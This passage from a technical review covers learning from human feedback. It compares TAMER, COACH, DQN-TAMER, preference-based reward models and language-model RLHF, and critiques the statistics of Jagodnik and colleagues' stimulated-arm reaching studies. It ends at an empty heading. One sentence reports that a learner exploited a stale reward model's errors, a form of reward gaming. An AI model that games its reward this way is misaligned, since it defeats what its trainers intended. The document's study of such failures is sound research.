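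With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one test of TAMER, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, then taught it to move forward near a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once, it moved forward. The single +1 was less than the reward TAMER predicted for staying, so it lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

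One of the researchers did all the training and used the strategies that COACH exploits, so the comparison shows what a skilled trainer can achieve with COACH. An ordinary user might see a smaller difference.

### DQN-TAMER: two predictions instead of one

A model of the person's scores can also work alongside an ordinary reward. The maze experiments of Arakawa and colleagues, described earlier, were tests of a method called DQN-TAMER, which learns two separate predictions. One, Q, estimates the total future reward from the task. The other, H, estimates the person's immediate feedback. The learner takes the action that maximises

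α_Q × Q(s, a) + α_H × H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1. The program multiplies α_H by 0.9999 at every step, so it falls to 0.90 after 1,000 steps and 0.37 after 10,000. The observer thus guides early exploration, and the task's own reward gradually takes over.

Keeping the predictions apart made the method much less sensitive to delay. The program had no data on how often the simulated observer's feedback came late, and it treated delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely when they weren't. DQN-TAMER still did better than the learner that added feedback to the reward, and better than Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER that learns from feedback alone.

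The wrong assumption probably did little harm because the program applies each judgement to the latest action and the two before it. No judgement is more than two steps late, so every judged action gets its own label, mixed with some that belong to its neighbours. The correct label recurs across visits, while the neighbours' labels vary. The learner that added feedback directly to the reward matched a judgement with the right action only when the feedback was immediate, 30% of the time. The program would also have missed the right action for any feedback that arrived five steps late.

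Missing feedback hurt Deep TAMER most. DQN-TAMER handled it best because it could still learn from the maze's own rewards, which were −0.01 for each step and 1 for reaching the goal. These rewards also let it keep improving after the observer left. Arakawa and colleagues repeated that test with a learner that could observe only the eight cells around it, and with a taxi that had to collect and deliver a passenger. DQN-TAMER again performed best, averaged over 30 runs in each environment.

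Feedback alone was also likely to fall short in these tests because the observer judged progress by counting rows and columns to the goal and ignored walls. It would have punished any detour that a wall made necessary, and a learner that follows only the observer cannot find out that the detour was right.

The researchers also built a small robot car that learned from a person's facial expressions, with happiness counted as +1 and expressions such as anger or disgust as −1. The software misread about 15% of expressions, turning praise into blame or the reverse, but the car still learned its maze. If errors are random, a good action gets an average score of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 instead of 1, so the signal is weaker but keeps its sign. The demonstration had no comparison group.

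### Learning a reward from comparisons

All these methods need someone to watch while the learner acts, at least at the beginning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed that requirement. They showed people two short clips of a learner's behaviour, asked which was better, and fitted a reward model to the answers. The model then supplied a reward at every timestep, including the vast majority that nobody watched.

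The reward model is a neural network that assigns a number to each observation and action. Let R_A and R_B be the sums of those numbers over clips A and B. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns them into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. If clip A totals 3 and clip B totals 2, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The program adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, since people make careless mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This lowers the 73% to 71%.

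This is the same logistic curve as in Du and colleagues' theory, but comparisons are more informative. A judge who directly compared their two policies, with totals of 20 and 19, would prefer the better one 73% of the time instead of saying "yes" to both almost every time. Comparisons fall on the steep part of the curve as long as the two clips have similar totals.

Comparing clips also removes the effect of a rater's general generosity. Adding a constant to the reward at every timestep raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preference does not change. Because the constant is arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues set it by giving the rewards an average of zero. In a task where the learner decides when an episode ends, an arbitrary constant could again lead it never to finish, or to finish as soon as possible. The researchers had removed variable-length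 episodes for a different reason. Ending an episode when a robot falls over reveals that falling is bad, and they wanted the learner to get that information only from people.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to make a comparison. They made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, and the learners nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. They made 5,500 for each of seven Atari games, where the results were more mixed. In both cases, people judged less than 1% of the learner's behaviour. On most tasks, a program that answered in their place did about as well or slightly better (see "What simulated trainers can and cannot show"). With 900 comparisons in under an hour, the researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward formula.

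"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared several ways of asking people for feedback. People found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. On the robot tasks, a model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to each clip's total reward, even when a program supplied the exact totals, probably because the totals varied so much in size. Neither model was consistently better on the Atari games. Clips taught the model much more per comparison than single frames did, though less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on.

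The timing of the questions also mattered. The researchers asked most often at the start, roughly halving the rate each time total training doubled, which is the opposite of what Harnack and colleagues advised. But the questions can't stop altogether. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model gave poor guidance about behaviour it hadn't been trained on, and the learner exploited its errors (see "Stability over long training").

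A reach on the simulated arm lasts two seconds, about as long as one of these clips, and 700 comparisons would take less time than the 500 ratings that each volunteer gave in one session of the 2017 arm study. A reward model could then supply a reward at each of the 100 timesteps, so the controller would no longer have to learn about early braking from a score at the end. The model would still have to infer which timesteps made people prefer one reach to another, which it could do only if its observations distinguished natural movement from unnatural. It would also become outdated as the user's muscles or preferences changed, so it would occasionally need a few new comparisons.

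### How language models use a small number of judgements

By 2026, the most familiar use of reward models was in training language models. In the terms used so far, the state is the prompt and the text already written, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is a complete response. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the standard loop, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, trainers use the comparisons to train a reward model, and the language model then writes new responses and learns from the reward model's scores. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likens the reward model's task to predicting a customer's star rating from the text of the review. Trainers can repeat the loop, using comparisons of the improved model's responses to refine the reward model.

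Reward models can extend human judgements to responses that people have not labelled. *RRC* (2026) trained reward models on 40,500 labelled comparisons, then used them to score responses to open-ended requests with no single correct answer. The labels came with written explanations of why one response was better, and some of the reward models also learned from these.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, needed no new human judgements at this stage. An existing public reward model scored every response the language model produced. The prompts came from a well-known collection of human preferences, but the training did not use the preferences. The designers chose this method over learning directly from a fixed set of comparisons so that the reward would apply to what the language model was currently writing. Human judgement shaped the result only through the reward model,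 which others had fitted earlier on other responses. The designers also added a penalty for length.

Such a score still usually arrives once per response. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes these outcome-level rewards from process-level rewards, which score intermediate reasoning steps, tool calls or conversation turns. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues report in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) that models judging only the final answer still dominated.

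For problems with a checkable answer, trainers can leave out the reward model as well. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The whole reward goes to the last token of the response. Training ran for 30 steps, with 128 prompts per batch and five responses per prompt. If each step used one batch, the program scored 19,200 responses without human ratings.

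| Reward | What people provide | When the learner gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | Comparisons, reused for many new responses | Usually once per response |
| Check of the final answer | Correct answers, prepared in advance | Once, at the last token |
| Step-by-step score | Judgements of single steps, or only final answers from which a model infers them | After each step |

A check of the final answer resembles the arm's end-of-episode score but gives even less information about partial success. A solution with 19 correct steps and one mistake gets the same 0 as nonsense. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each with two equally plausible choices. A learner that guesses has about a one in a million chance of getting the whole solution right, and every reward is 0 until it does. With a check after each step, the learner needs at most two tries per step, or 40 in all.

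*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a more general version of this. To improve substantially on the original model in the worst case, any method needs a number of outcome checks that grows exponentially with the length of the response. Checks after every token can remove this exponential growth. The result is compatible with the finding that the number of segments hardly matters when a judge reports exact totals. A total rises with each good step, so the learner can compare two imperfect attempts, whereas a correctness check gives both of them 0. The worst case also matters less for a model that already solves some of the problems. Starting from a copied PD controller gave the arm a similar advantage, because some of its reaches succeeded from the beginning.

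*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) classifies step-by-step reward models as a form of credit assignment, since their main use is to show which part of a response led to the result. These models need people to read and mark every step, which costs far more than marking only the final answer.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes a way to learn scores for individual reasoning steps from final answers alone. The method treats a chain of reasoning as only as good as its worst step, and assigns most of the blame for a wrong answer to that step. Sharing the blame equally would penalise the correct steps too. Finding the worst step requires good step scores, and learning those scores requires knowing which step to blame, so the method learns both together from many solved and failed problems. Similarly, a few timesteps of weak braking can make an otherwise good reach overshoot, and sharing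 the low score equally among all 100 timesteps would mostly penalise stimulation that didn't contribute to the overshoot.

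## Rewards from people compared with automated rewards

Jagodnik and colleagues (2017) added each person's score directly to the automated reward, rather than fitting a model to people's judgements. The resulting controllers succeeded more often than those trained on the automated reward alone, and slightly less often than those trained with a simulated trainer. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the judgements themselves.

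### Ten people and 25,000 scores

Seven men and three women, all under 40, each trained one controller. In each session, the controller went through the same 50 random reaches ten times in the same order, with an average distance of 32 cm from start to target. Each session continued with the controller from the previous one. After five sessions, each person had scored 2,500 reaches.

Participants scored each reach from −2 to +2. The researchers suggested criteria beforehand but let participants judge in their own way. The screen showed the hand and the target as dots, without the ring that marks the target zone, so participants couldn't see exactly where the zone ended. The simulated trainer's scores depended on that boundary.

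The program multiplied each score by 20 and added the result to the automated reward at the last timestep, so a +2 was worth 40 points. By comparison, a hand that starts 32 cm away and moves steadily to the target in one second loses about 27 points in total distance penalties.

For comparison, Jagodnik and colleagues trained ten controllers on the automated reward alone and ten on the automated reward plus the simulated trainer's scores, also for five sessions of 500 reaches.

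### Success during training

The PD controller succeeded on 40% of the training movements. All three groups of learning controllers did better than that and kept improving. For the controllers trained by people, the fitted success rate rose by 4.1 percentage points per session, from about 68% in the first to about 85% in the fifth. Jagodnik and colleagues present this increase as evidence that human rewards improved accuracy. But the controllers that received only the automated reward also improved, so comparing the groups gives better evidence of the effect of human rewards.

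The table gives the p-values for dwell success in the last 100 reaches of each session. The group named first in each column heading had the higher average.

| Session | People over automated reward alone | Simulated trainer over people | Simulated trainer over automated reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 0.03 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.065 | < 0.0001 |
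| 4 | 0.0037 | 0.047 | < 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.069 | < 0.0001 |

In Session 1, an overall test found no significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.058), so the researchers did not compare pairs.

People's scores thus gave an advantage over the automated reward from Session 2 onwards. Jagodnik and colleagues also describe the final success rates with people and with the simulated trainer as statistically indistinguishable, because p was 0.07, but this does not show that the rates were equal. With ten controllers in each group, a standard test has less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 1.3 standard deviations. The simulated trainer's average was higher in every session, and significantly higher in two of the four sessions the researchers tested. To support a claim of equality, they would have needed to set in advance the largest difference they would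 consider unimportant, then show that the true difference was probably smaller.

The success measure also favours the simulated trainer, whose scores closely match it. A person might instead have rewarded reaches that looked natural, and the success rate would not reflect any resulting improvement in how naturally the controller moved.

### Performance on 500 new reaches

After training, the researchers turned learning off and tested the controllers on 500 movements that none of them had practised. The arm's flexors were still at half strength.

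| Controller | Success | Time to settle | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with people's scores | 98.26% | 1.01 s | 12.83 cm |
| Trained with the simulated trainer | 99.20% | 0.95 s | 11.58 cm |
| PD controller | 43.0% | 1.36 s | 12.88 cm |

On average, a controller trained by a person missed about 9 of the 500 targets, one trained by the program missed 4, and the PD controller missed 285.

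The success rate was much higher in testing than in training, probably because testing had no exploration noise. The new movements were slightly shorter, averaging 28 cm, but they can't have been much easier, since the PD controller's success rate rose by only three points.

This makes it unfortunate that the test left out the controllers trained on the automated reward alone. They had done worse in training, but they too had been moving with noise. Without it, they might have reached almost every target or still missed many. The test therefore shows that controllers trained partly on people's scores can handle new reaches, but not that they needed the scores to do so. (How the choice of training movements affects this is the subject of "Variety of training tasks".)

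Jagodnik and colleagues report a significant advantage for the simulated trainer over people on every measure in the table, with D = 0.60 and p = 0.03 for each. D, the statistic from their Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. With ten controllers in each group, the exact p-value for a D of 0.60 is 0.052, and the reported 0.03 matches a common large-sample approximation. Comparing the averages instead, and treating the reported spreads as standard deviations, gives p-values of about 0.04 for success, 0.03 for time and 0.003 for overshoot. The simulated trainer's advantage is probably real and is clearest for overshoot, but for success and time it is too small to matter much in practice.

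The researchers also say that controllers trained by people beat the PD controller on overshoot, but the difference is half a millimetre, and controllers trained by different people varied by about 9 mm. The averages leave out reaches that never entered the target zone, so the PD controller's figure is probably based on a different selection of reaches.

Even the controllers trained by the simulated trainer overshot by an average of nearly 12 cm, although its rule gave a +2 only for overshoots under 3 cm. A final score has almost no direct influence on actions more than about 15 timesteps earlier, which may explain why the controllers learned to end in the zone but not to get there without overshooting.

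### How people scored

The simulated trainer's average score rose in every session, because its controllers succeeded more often. People's average rose only slightly, with some dips, and was significantly lower than the simulated trainer's in all five sessions.

The ten participants seemed to fall into two groups. Four gave scores about as positive as the simulated trainer's, and six were harsher. Between the first session and the last, the average score rose by 0.47 points among the four and by 0.05 among the six. Two people gave more negative than positive scores overall. Jagodnik and colleagues found no association between how positive a person's scores were and how well their controller learned.

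If reaches got better while scores hardly rose, people may have raised their standards, as MacGlashan and colleagues' participants did with their virtual dogs. Data from the arm study could test this. Each participant rated the same video of 50 recorded reaches at the start and end of every session, so falling ratings would suggest that participants had become stricter. The researchers used the video to measure consistency and do not report whether its ratings fell.

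Each person's consistency was measured as the standard deviation of the ten ratings they gave each recorded reach, averaged over the 50 reaches. The rank correlation between this measure and the success rate of the person's controller at the end of Session 5 was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

That estimate comes from only ten people, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 0.7, so consistency could have mattered a good deal. People did nearly as well as a perfectly consistent program, which Jagodnik and colleagues also take as evidence that the controller isn't sensitive to consistency. But inconsistency could be part of the reason people did slightly worse.

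The size of the scores might also have hidden some inconsistency. The algorithm published with the 2017 study doesn't cap the TD error, but if the program kept Thomas's cap, a person who wavered between +1 and +2 would usually have given the controller the same signal.

### Would meaningless scores have worked too?

Some of the advantage of human rewards over the automated reward might come from larger changes to the networks rather than from people's judgement. Adding up to 40 points at the end of a reach can greatly increase the TD error, and therefore how much the networks change, whatever the score means. Thomas's controller had improved, though less reliably, even when random negative numbers replaced the TD error. The study describes no controllers trained on random or shuffled scores, which could help test this explanation.

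A good control would be to train a new controller on each person's 2,500 scores in random order. The scores would have the same average and spread but no connection to the reaches. A second group of controllers could receive the person's average score after every reach, to test the effect of a constant bonus or penalty. It would be surprising if either worked as well as real judgements over 2,500 reaches, but the study's results don't rule it out.

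The gap between people and the simulated trainer is weak evidence that the content of the rewards mattered, since both used the same scale and weight. However, the simulated trainer also gave more positive scores, which could explain the gap instead.

Every reach got both a person's score and an automated reward, so the study also can't show what would happen with one score per ten reaches or with people's scores alone.

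### People training a prosthesis and a robot

Pilarski and colleagues trained a controller on human rewards alone. They recorded muscle signals from an able-bodied person who reached, relaxed and pulled back an arm on cue. The controller had to learn how fast to turn the elbow and wrist of a simulated robot arm in response to these signals.

In one experiment, a program gave a reward of +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians (about 6°) of their targets and −0.5 otherwise. In the other, a person saw the target posture superimposed on the arm and pressed keys to give +0.5 or −0.5. If the person pressed nothing, the reward was 0.

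Both controllers kept the joints on target for most of the evaluation, even with muscle signals recorded on a different day. The controller trained with human rewards took 300,000 timesteps, with less than ten minutes of human interaction, and the one trained with automated rewards took 750,000. The researchers chose both training lengths and did not report how soon each controller became accurate, so these figures don't show that human rewards train a controller faster. They also did not report success rates.

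The program carried the reward from each key press over into the following timesteps. Without this, the TD error stayed high and the controller did not settle on an accurate policy. This method rewarded actions that came after the press, whereas TAMER spreads the reward backwards over the actions that the person may have been judging. Rewarding later actions is probably less of a problem when the arm holds each posture for ten seconds, since the actions just after a press are often similar to those just before it. In a two-second reach, the later actions might belong to a different phase of the movement.

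This controller also learned how much to explore. Pilarski and colleagues warn that prolonged inconsistency from the trainer could raise the TD error, which would increase exploration and damage a policy that was already good. The arm controller doesn't have this weakness because its noise has a fixed size. Even if inconsistent scores did little harm to the arm controller, they might do more in a controller that adjusts its own exploration.

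*Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) compared human and computed rewards on a Nao robot. The robot's right elbow moved back and forth between two positions, and the controller had to make the left elbow match it. A person wore an armband that measured muscle activity as an input to the controller, and could press keys to give rewards of +1 or −0.5. The preliminary results suggested that adding the human rewards to a computed reward could help.

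The benefit of human feedback seems to depend on how informative the computed reward already is. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017) reports that human feedback had significantly improved learning when the computed penalty was the same for every miss. In the paper's own experiment, the penalty grew with the error, and feedback made no significant difference. The simulated arm's automated reward is also graded by distance, but it gives little incentive to settle just inside the target zone instead of just outside it, which may have left more room for people's scores to help.

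The 2017 robot experiment mainly tested whether people could control a robot and judge it at the same time. Thirteen people did the task in three ways, in random order: controlling the robot without giving feedback, giving feedback while a program supplied the muscle signals, and doing both. Each run lasted about five minutes and included the computed reward.

Mathewson and Pilarski conclude that people gave less feedback when they also had to control the robot. The feedback looked sparser over time, but the total number of key presses did not differ significantly. The quality of the muscle signals did not differ significantly either, although several participants said it was hard to concentrate on both tasks.

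The timing of feedback is perhaps more important than the total amount. When the robot's arm started to move, people shifted their attention to their own muscle signal and gave less feedback until the arm was steady. On a stimulated arm, this gap would fall during the movement, when braking errors happen. Asking for a score after each reach avoids this conflict, but it still requires attention that the user may want for the hand's next task.

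Some participants pressed the feedback keys more than 400 times in a run, while others pressed them far less. Those who gave the most feedback tended to have more accurate robots. Mathewson and Pilarski based this on a plot of individual results and didn't report a statistical test. People who gave more feedback might also have been paying closer attention, which could have improved their results in other ways.

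### When an added reward changes the goal

Adding a person's score to an automated reward can help the controller find the behaviour that reward already favours, or it can change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the controller moves from state s to state s′, add

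F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Over a whole episode, the potentials of the states in between cancel out. With T timesteps, the discounted total of the added rewards is

γᵀ × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

Because the controller can't change where it starts, the added total is the same for every policy if the potential of every final state is zero, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The added rewards can still speed up learning because they arrive during the episode. Ng and colleagues also proved that, under a few assumptions, a fixed added reward must have this form to guarantee that the best policy never changes.

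Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, ignoring the discount, the added rewards must sum to zero whenever the controller returns to a state it has already visited. If the potential is minus the distance to the target in centimetres, moving the hand from 10 cm away to 6 cm away earns 4 points, and moving it back loses 4. The positive circuits that Knox and Stone found in trainers' scores break this rule because each round trip earns a positive total.

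The final scores in the arm studies do not satisfy the condition, because two reaches can end in the same state and get different scores if one overshot on the way. No potential based on the state could produce those scores, so adding them can change which policy is best. The size of the change depends on the weight given to the scores.

Automated and human rewards can rank the same two reaching movements in opposite orders. In an invented example, a fast reach that overshoots has an automated total of −25 and a human score of +1, while a slower, cleaner reach has an automated total of −35 and a human score of +2.

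| Weight on the score | Fast reach | Clean reach | Better reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 | −35 | Fast |
| 5 | −20 | −25 | Fast |
| 10 | −15 | −15 | Tie |
| 20 | −5 | 5 | Clean |

Choosing a weight of 20 is thus partly a decision about how much speed and distance to give up for a reach that the person prefers. (The table ignores the discount, which hides most of the final score from early actions and so weakens this trade-off in practice.)

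Whether a change in the best policy is desirable depends on why a person is giving rewards. If the formula describes the goal correctly and the person is only speeding up learning, the change is an error. But if the person is expressing preferences that the formula leaves out, a guarantee that the best policy stays the same would defeat the purpose. Jagodnik and colleagues suggest exploring Ng and colleagues' work in future but do not apply it.

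### Eight ways to combine the signals

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where the reward formula is correct and a person's feedback guides learning. They returned to the simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley, with a reward of −1 for every timestep until it gets out. They took two of the 19 TAMER models that people had already trained for this task, a typical one and the best one, and tried eight ways of using their predictions to help a conventional learner.

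The learner estimates Q, the total future reward for each action in each state. The table compares each method's total reward over 500 attempts with that of the same learner without human guidance.

| How the learner used the predicted human score | Did its influence shrink over time? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added it to Q only when choosing an action | Yes | Best with both models |
| Sometimes took the action that TAMER would take | Yes | Second best |
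| Added it to the reward | Yes | Better |
| Added it to Q for both choosing and learning | No | Better |
| Used it to set the starting values of Q | No | Not consistently better |
| Added TAMER's choice as an extra action | No | Better with the best model, much worse with the typical one |
| Used it as an extra input for estimating Q | No | Worse |
| Turned it into a potential-based reward | No | Little effect |

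In the three methods where the influence shrank, the weight or probability fell by 2% after each attempt, leaving about 13% after 100 attempts and almost none after 500. The person could steer early exploration without permanently changing the goal. These methods also achieved better final performance than the conventional learner did after 1,000 attempts.

The potential-based reward is the only one of the eight designed around Ng and colleagues' condition, and it made the least difference. Knox and Stone built the potential by giving each state the highest score that the model predicted for any action there, which discards the differences between the actions' predicted scores. They suggest that people's scores convey much more about which action is better in a given state than about which states are better. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which uses only comparisons between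 actions.

The results depended heavily on the starting values of Q. The conventional learner did best when Q started at 0 for every action, the best imaginable total. Each action it tried then had a lower estimate than the untried ones, which encouraged exploration. With human guidance, however, the good actions were the first to have their estimates lowered. The combined methods mostly worked better with starting values of about −120, and the table gives those results.

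The ranking might not carry over to other problems, because it comes from one task and two people's models, and Knox and Stone reported each method at the best of several settings. Their task also reverses the roles that the two kinds of reward have on the arm. The car's reward was correct by definition but gave almost no information until the car reached the goal, while the human model could score every action. On the arm, the formula gives detailed information at every timestep but may leave out what the user cares about, and the person gives one score at the end.

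Of the eight methods, the arm studies' approach is closest to adding the prediction to the reward, except that they use the raw score instead of a model's prediction and never reduce its weight. Keeping the weight constant makes sense for a user with lasting preferences. If a simulated trainer only guides the early training, as Jagodnik and colleagues propose, its scores should fade rather than the user's. The researchers have not tested the handover to the user's scores, and they note that earlier work combining computed and human rewards in sequence succeeded only with careful tuning.

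## Variety of training tasks

The controllers in the 2017 study practised 50 different reaches and then succeeded on nearly all of 500 new ones. Practising 10 might have been enough, or practising 500 might have worked better. The number matters because a human trainer can give only a limited number of scores, either to repeats of a few reaches or to many different ones.

Variety here means how many distinct tasks a controller trains on and how much they differ. It is separate from the number of attempts, since 500 attempts can be 50 tries at each of ten reaches or one try at each of 500. It is also separate from difficulty. A random set of ten reaches may happen to include several long ones that depend on the weakened flexors, and a controller may do badly on that set only because those reaches are harder. Success on new tasks also depends on how much they differ from the training tasks.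 A reach with a full mug in the hand differs from them much more than another reach within the same joint range does.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes between collecting more attempts in a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under fixed rules, and building new worlds with different rules. Experiment 3 of the 2016 arm study added tasks under fixed rules. The arm, its muscles and the reward stayed the same, and only the start and target positions varied.

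### Experiment 3: ten to 500 reaches

Jagodnik and colleagues trained controllers for 500 episodes on sets of 10, 20, 25, 50, 100, 125, 250 or 500 distinct reaches, sizes chosen because they divide evenly into 500. They made five runs at each size. Each set was part of the next larger one. In the full set, the average distance from start to target was 31 cm.

The controllers earned the zone reward for every timestep the hand spent in the target zone. The learning rates were lower than in the other experiments, at 70 instead of 150 for the actor and 0.1 instead of 1 for the critic. The researchers chose these rates because they worked across a wide range of set sizes, but this choice may have evened out some differences.

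A Kruskal–Wallis test compared the eight sizes on four measures. Its statistic, H, is larger when the groups' average ranks differ more, and with eight groups it must exceed about 14.07 to be significant at the 0.05 level. The p-values below are calculated from H because the study reports only that all four were above 0.05.

| Measure | H | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|
| Success over all 500 reaches | 13.52 | 0.06 |
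| Success over the last 100 reaches | 12.3 | 0.09 |
| Net learning | 7.28 | 0.40 |
| Change in settling time | 11.21 | 0.13 |

The conclusion in the study's abstract that variety "did not affect learning" is too strong. H for overall success only just missed the threshold, and set size accounts for about 35% of the variation in the ranks on that measure, compared with an average of about 18% expected by chance. With five runs at each size, a comparison between two sizes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about two standard deviations or larger, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

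The test also ignores the order of the sizes, so if success rose steadily from 10 reaches to 500, H would be the same as if the same eight averages came in a jumbled order. A trend test would have been more likely to detect a gradual effect.

The particular reaches drawn for training could have hidden a real effect or created a false one. The study describes a single family of nested sets, so all five runs at a given size probably used the same reaches. If the first ten happened to be easy, the smallest set would look better than it should, and more runs on the same ten would not correct this.

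### What carries over from one reach to another

Experiment 3 measured success during training. Controllers trained on ten reaches had tried each one about 40 times before the last 100 episodes, while those trained on 500 faced a new reach in each of those episodes. If the two groups did about equally well, the second group must have relied on its starting policy and on what it had learned from other reaches. This is some evidence that learning carries over. But the researchers did not test the ten-reach controllers on unpractised reaches, so the experiment can't show that ten are enough for the whole workspace.

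Several conditions made it easier for learning from one reach to carry over to others. Every reach came from the same workspace. The flexors were weak throughout, so learning to stimulate them harder would help in many reaches. The policy copied from the PD controller already applied one rule everywhere and needed only adjustment. The actor had only about 120 connections between units, which left little capacity to memorise a separate solution for each reach.

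The network uses the same connections for all reaches, so practice on one can also make another worse. Straightening the elbow relies mainly on the extensors, which kept their full strength, while the flexors only brake the movement. A controller that practised mostly bending might learn to stimulate the flexors so strongly that the arm stops short when it straightens. Including a few straightening reaches in the training set would expose the problem.

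A rough count shows how likely a small set is to leave such gaps. Each reach has four angles, a starting angle and a target angle at each of the two joints. Dividing each angle's range in half gives 16 kinds of reach. Ten reaches drawn uniformly at random include between seven and eight of these kinds on average, and 50 include about 15. Dividing each range into thirds gives 81 kinds, of which 50 reaches include about 37 and 500 include nearly all. Ten reaches could be plenty if one correction suits every kind, but even 50 would leave many gaps if each of the 81 kinds needed its own.

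In the 2017 study, Jagodnik and colleagues wrote that training on a wide range of tasks would be important for producing a controller that generalises. They contrasted their approach with iterative learning control, which repeats a predefined trajectory and uses the errors from one attempt to correct the next. That method can make stimulated arms follow a path accurately, but it performs poorly on movements that are not very similar to the practised ones because its corrections are tied to one trajectory. An actor-critic instead learns a rule that it can apply from any position.

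### Dividing 500 scores

In Experiment 3, a single attempt could bring dozens of rewards, whereas a person gives one score per reach. The lack of a significant difference in that experiment therefore doesn't show that variety is harmless when human scores are the main source of information.

Suppose a trainer has 500 scores to give, and each is a noisy measurement of how much some change to the policy, such as earlier braking, improves a reach. Scores for the same reach vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. The true benefit also differs from reach to reach, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If there are k distinct reaches, each gets 500/k scores, and the typical errors are

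error for one practised reach = 1 / √(500/k)

error for the average over all possible reaches = √(0.5²/k + 1/500)

| Distinct reaches | Scores for each | Error for one practised reach | Error for the average over all reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Scoring 500 different reaches is the best way to find a change that helps in general, although repeating ten reaches works best for getting those ten right. If the benefit were the same for every reach, variety would not affect the error in the last column, which would be 0.04 in every row. If the benefit for one reach gave no information about the others, each reach's benefit could be estimated only from its own scores, and a single score would be nearly useless.

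Repetition also helps the arm controller, although it doesn't calculate averages like these. The target angles are part of the state, so the critic can gradually learn what score a particular reach usually gets. When every reach is new, the critic has to estimate the score from similar reaches. An easy reach that would earn +2 with almost any stimulation can then reinforce useless noise, as a generous trainer's early scores can.

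Language-model training often deals with this by having the model answer each problem several times. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) took each answer's reward, subtracted the average for the group of answers to that problem, and divided by the group's standard deviation. A correct answer to an easy problem therefore counts for less than a correct answer to a hard one. They compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers. For a given number of distinct problems, groups of 32 gave the best results, but smaller groups did better when computing power was limited.

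Human scores are limited in much the same way, because every extra attempt at a reach needs another score. If the finding applies to the arm, a trainer with 500 scores would do better with a few tries at each of many reaches than with 50 tries at each of ten. The 2017 study used ten tries at each of 50 reaches per session, which is a reasonable compromise. But neither arm study varied the number of reaches while giving one score per reach, so there is no direct evidence for that choice.

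### How many levels a game-playing agent needs

Research on video games has measured the gap between success on training tasks and success on new ones, which Experiment 3 did not measure. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, 2018) reports that agents trained on a single level usually overfit, meaning they learn that level and fail on others.

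*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an idea of how many training levels it takes to prevent overfitting. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 computer-generated levels, for 200 million timesteps per set, and tested them on levels held back from training. Agents overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. Beyond a certain point, larger sets also improved performance on the training levels in many of the games. The researchers think that varied levels act as a curriculum, in which learning some levels helps the agent with others.

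*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 training levels in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds, were enough for agents to perform similarly on new levels. It also notes that agents usually need more interaction to learn more levels. With a human trainer, the extra interaction could require more scores.

An arm researcher can't work out from these numbers how many reaches to use. Game-playing agents generally have much larger networks and receive far more detailed observations, so they can recognise a particular level and memorise what to do there. The arm controller has a small network and a copied policy, so it probably needs far fewer tasks, but a larger network trained from scratch might need more.

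Justesen also found that success on human-designed levels depended heavily on how the program generated the training levels. The arm studies raise a similar concern because both drew their reaches at random, while people in daily life move repeatedly between a few places, such as the table and the mouth. The 500 test reaches in 2017 came from the same joint range as the training reaches, so they were new but the same kind of movement.

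### Variety when rewards are sparse

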